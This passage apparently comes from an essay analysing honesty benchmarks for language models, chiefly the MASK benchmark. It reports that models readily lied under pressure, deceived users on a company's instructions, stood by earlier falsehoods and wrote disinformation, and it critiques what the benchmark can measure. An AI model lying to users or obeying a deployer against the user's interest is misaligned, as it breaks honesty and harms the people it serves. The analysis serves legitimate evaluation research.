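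*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) reports that even the best models readily lied under pressure on the benchmark, which contains more than 1,500 examples of six kinds. Some put the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient. Others give it private facts and encourage it to tell the user something false, or test whether it will stand by a falsehood it has already told. The rest ask it to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or produce disinformation.

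Sincere agreement cannot easily explain a lie in these scenarios, because an instruction to promote a false story gives the model no reason to believe it. The results therefore support the view that something outweighed or replaced a concern for truth, but in many cases it was not the user's approval. A model that deceives a user on a company's instructions is obeying the company, and a model that writes disinformation at a user's request may not be lying to that user.

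*The MASK Benchmark* also can't distinguish a model whose concern for truth is outweighed from one that is indifferent to truth. A model that praises a product it represents as faulty may be somewhat reluctant to do so, or it may be ready to praise any product. To find out which, researchers could add a version of each scenario in which the same claim is true, as the Marketplace experiment did by changing one entry in the product list. A model with some concern for truth should make the claim more often when it is true.

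The benchmark can identify a lie only when a model contradicts a belief it holds consistently, so it excludes questions on which the model has no consistent belief. This also limits it as a test for bullshit, because Frankfurt would most expect bullshit on those questions.
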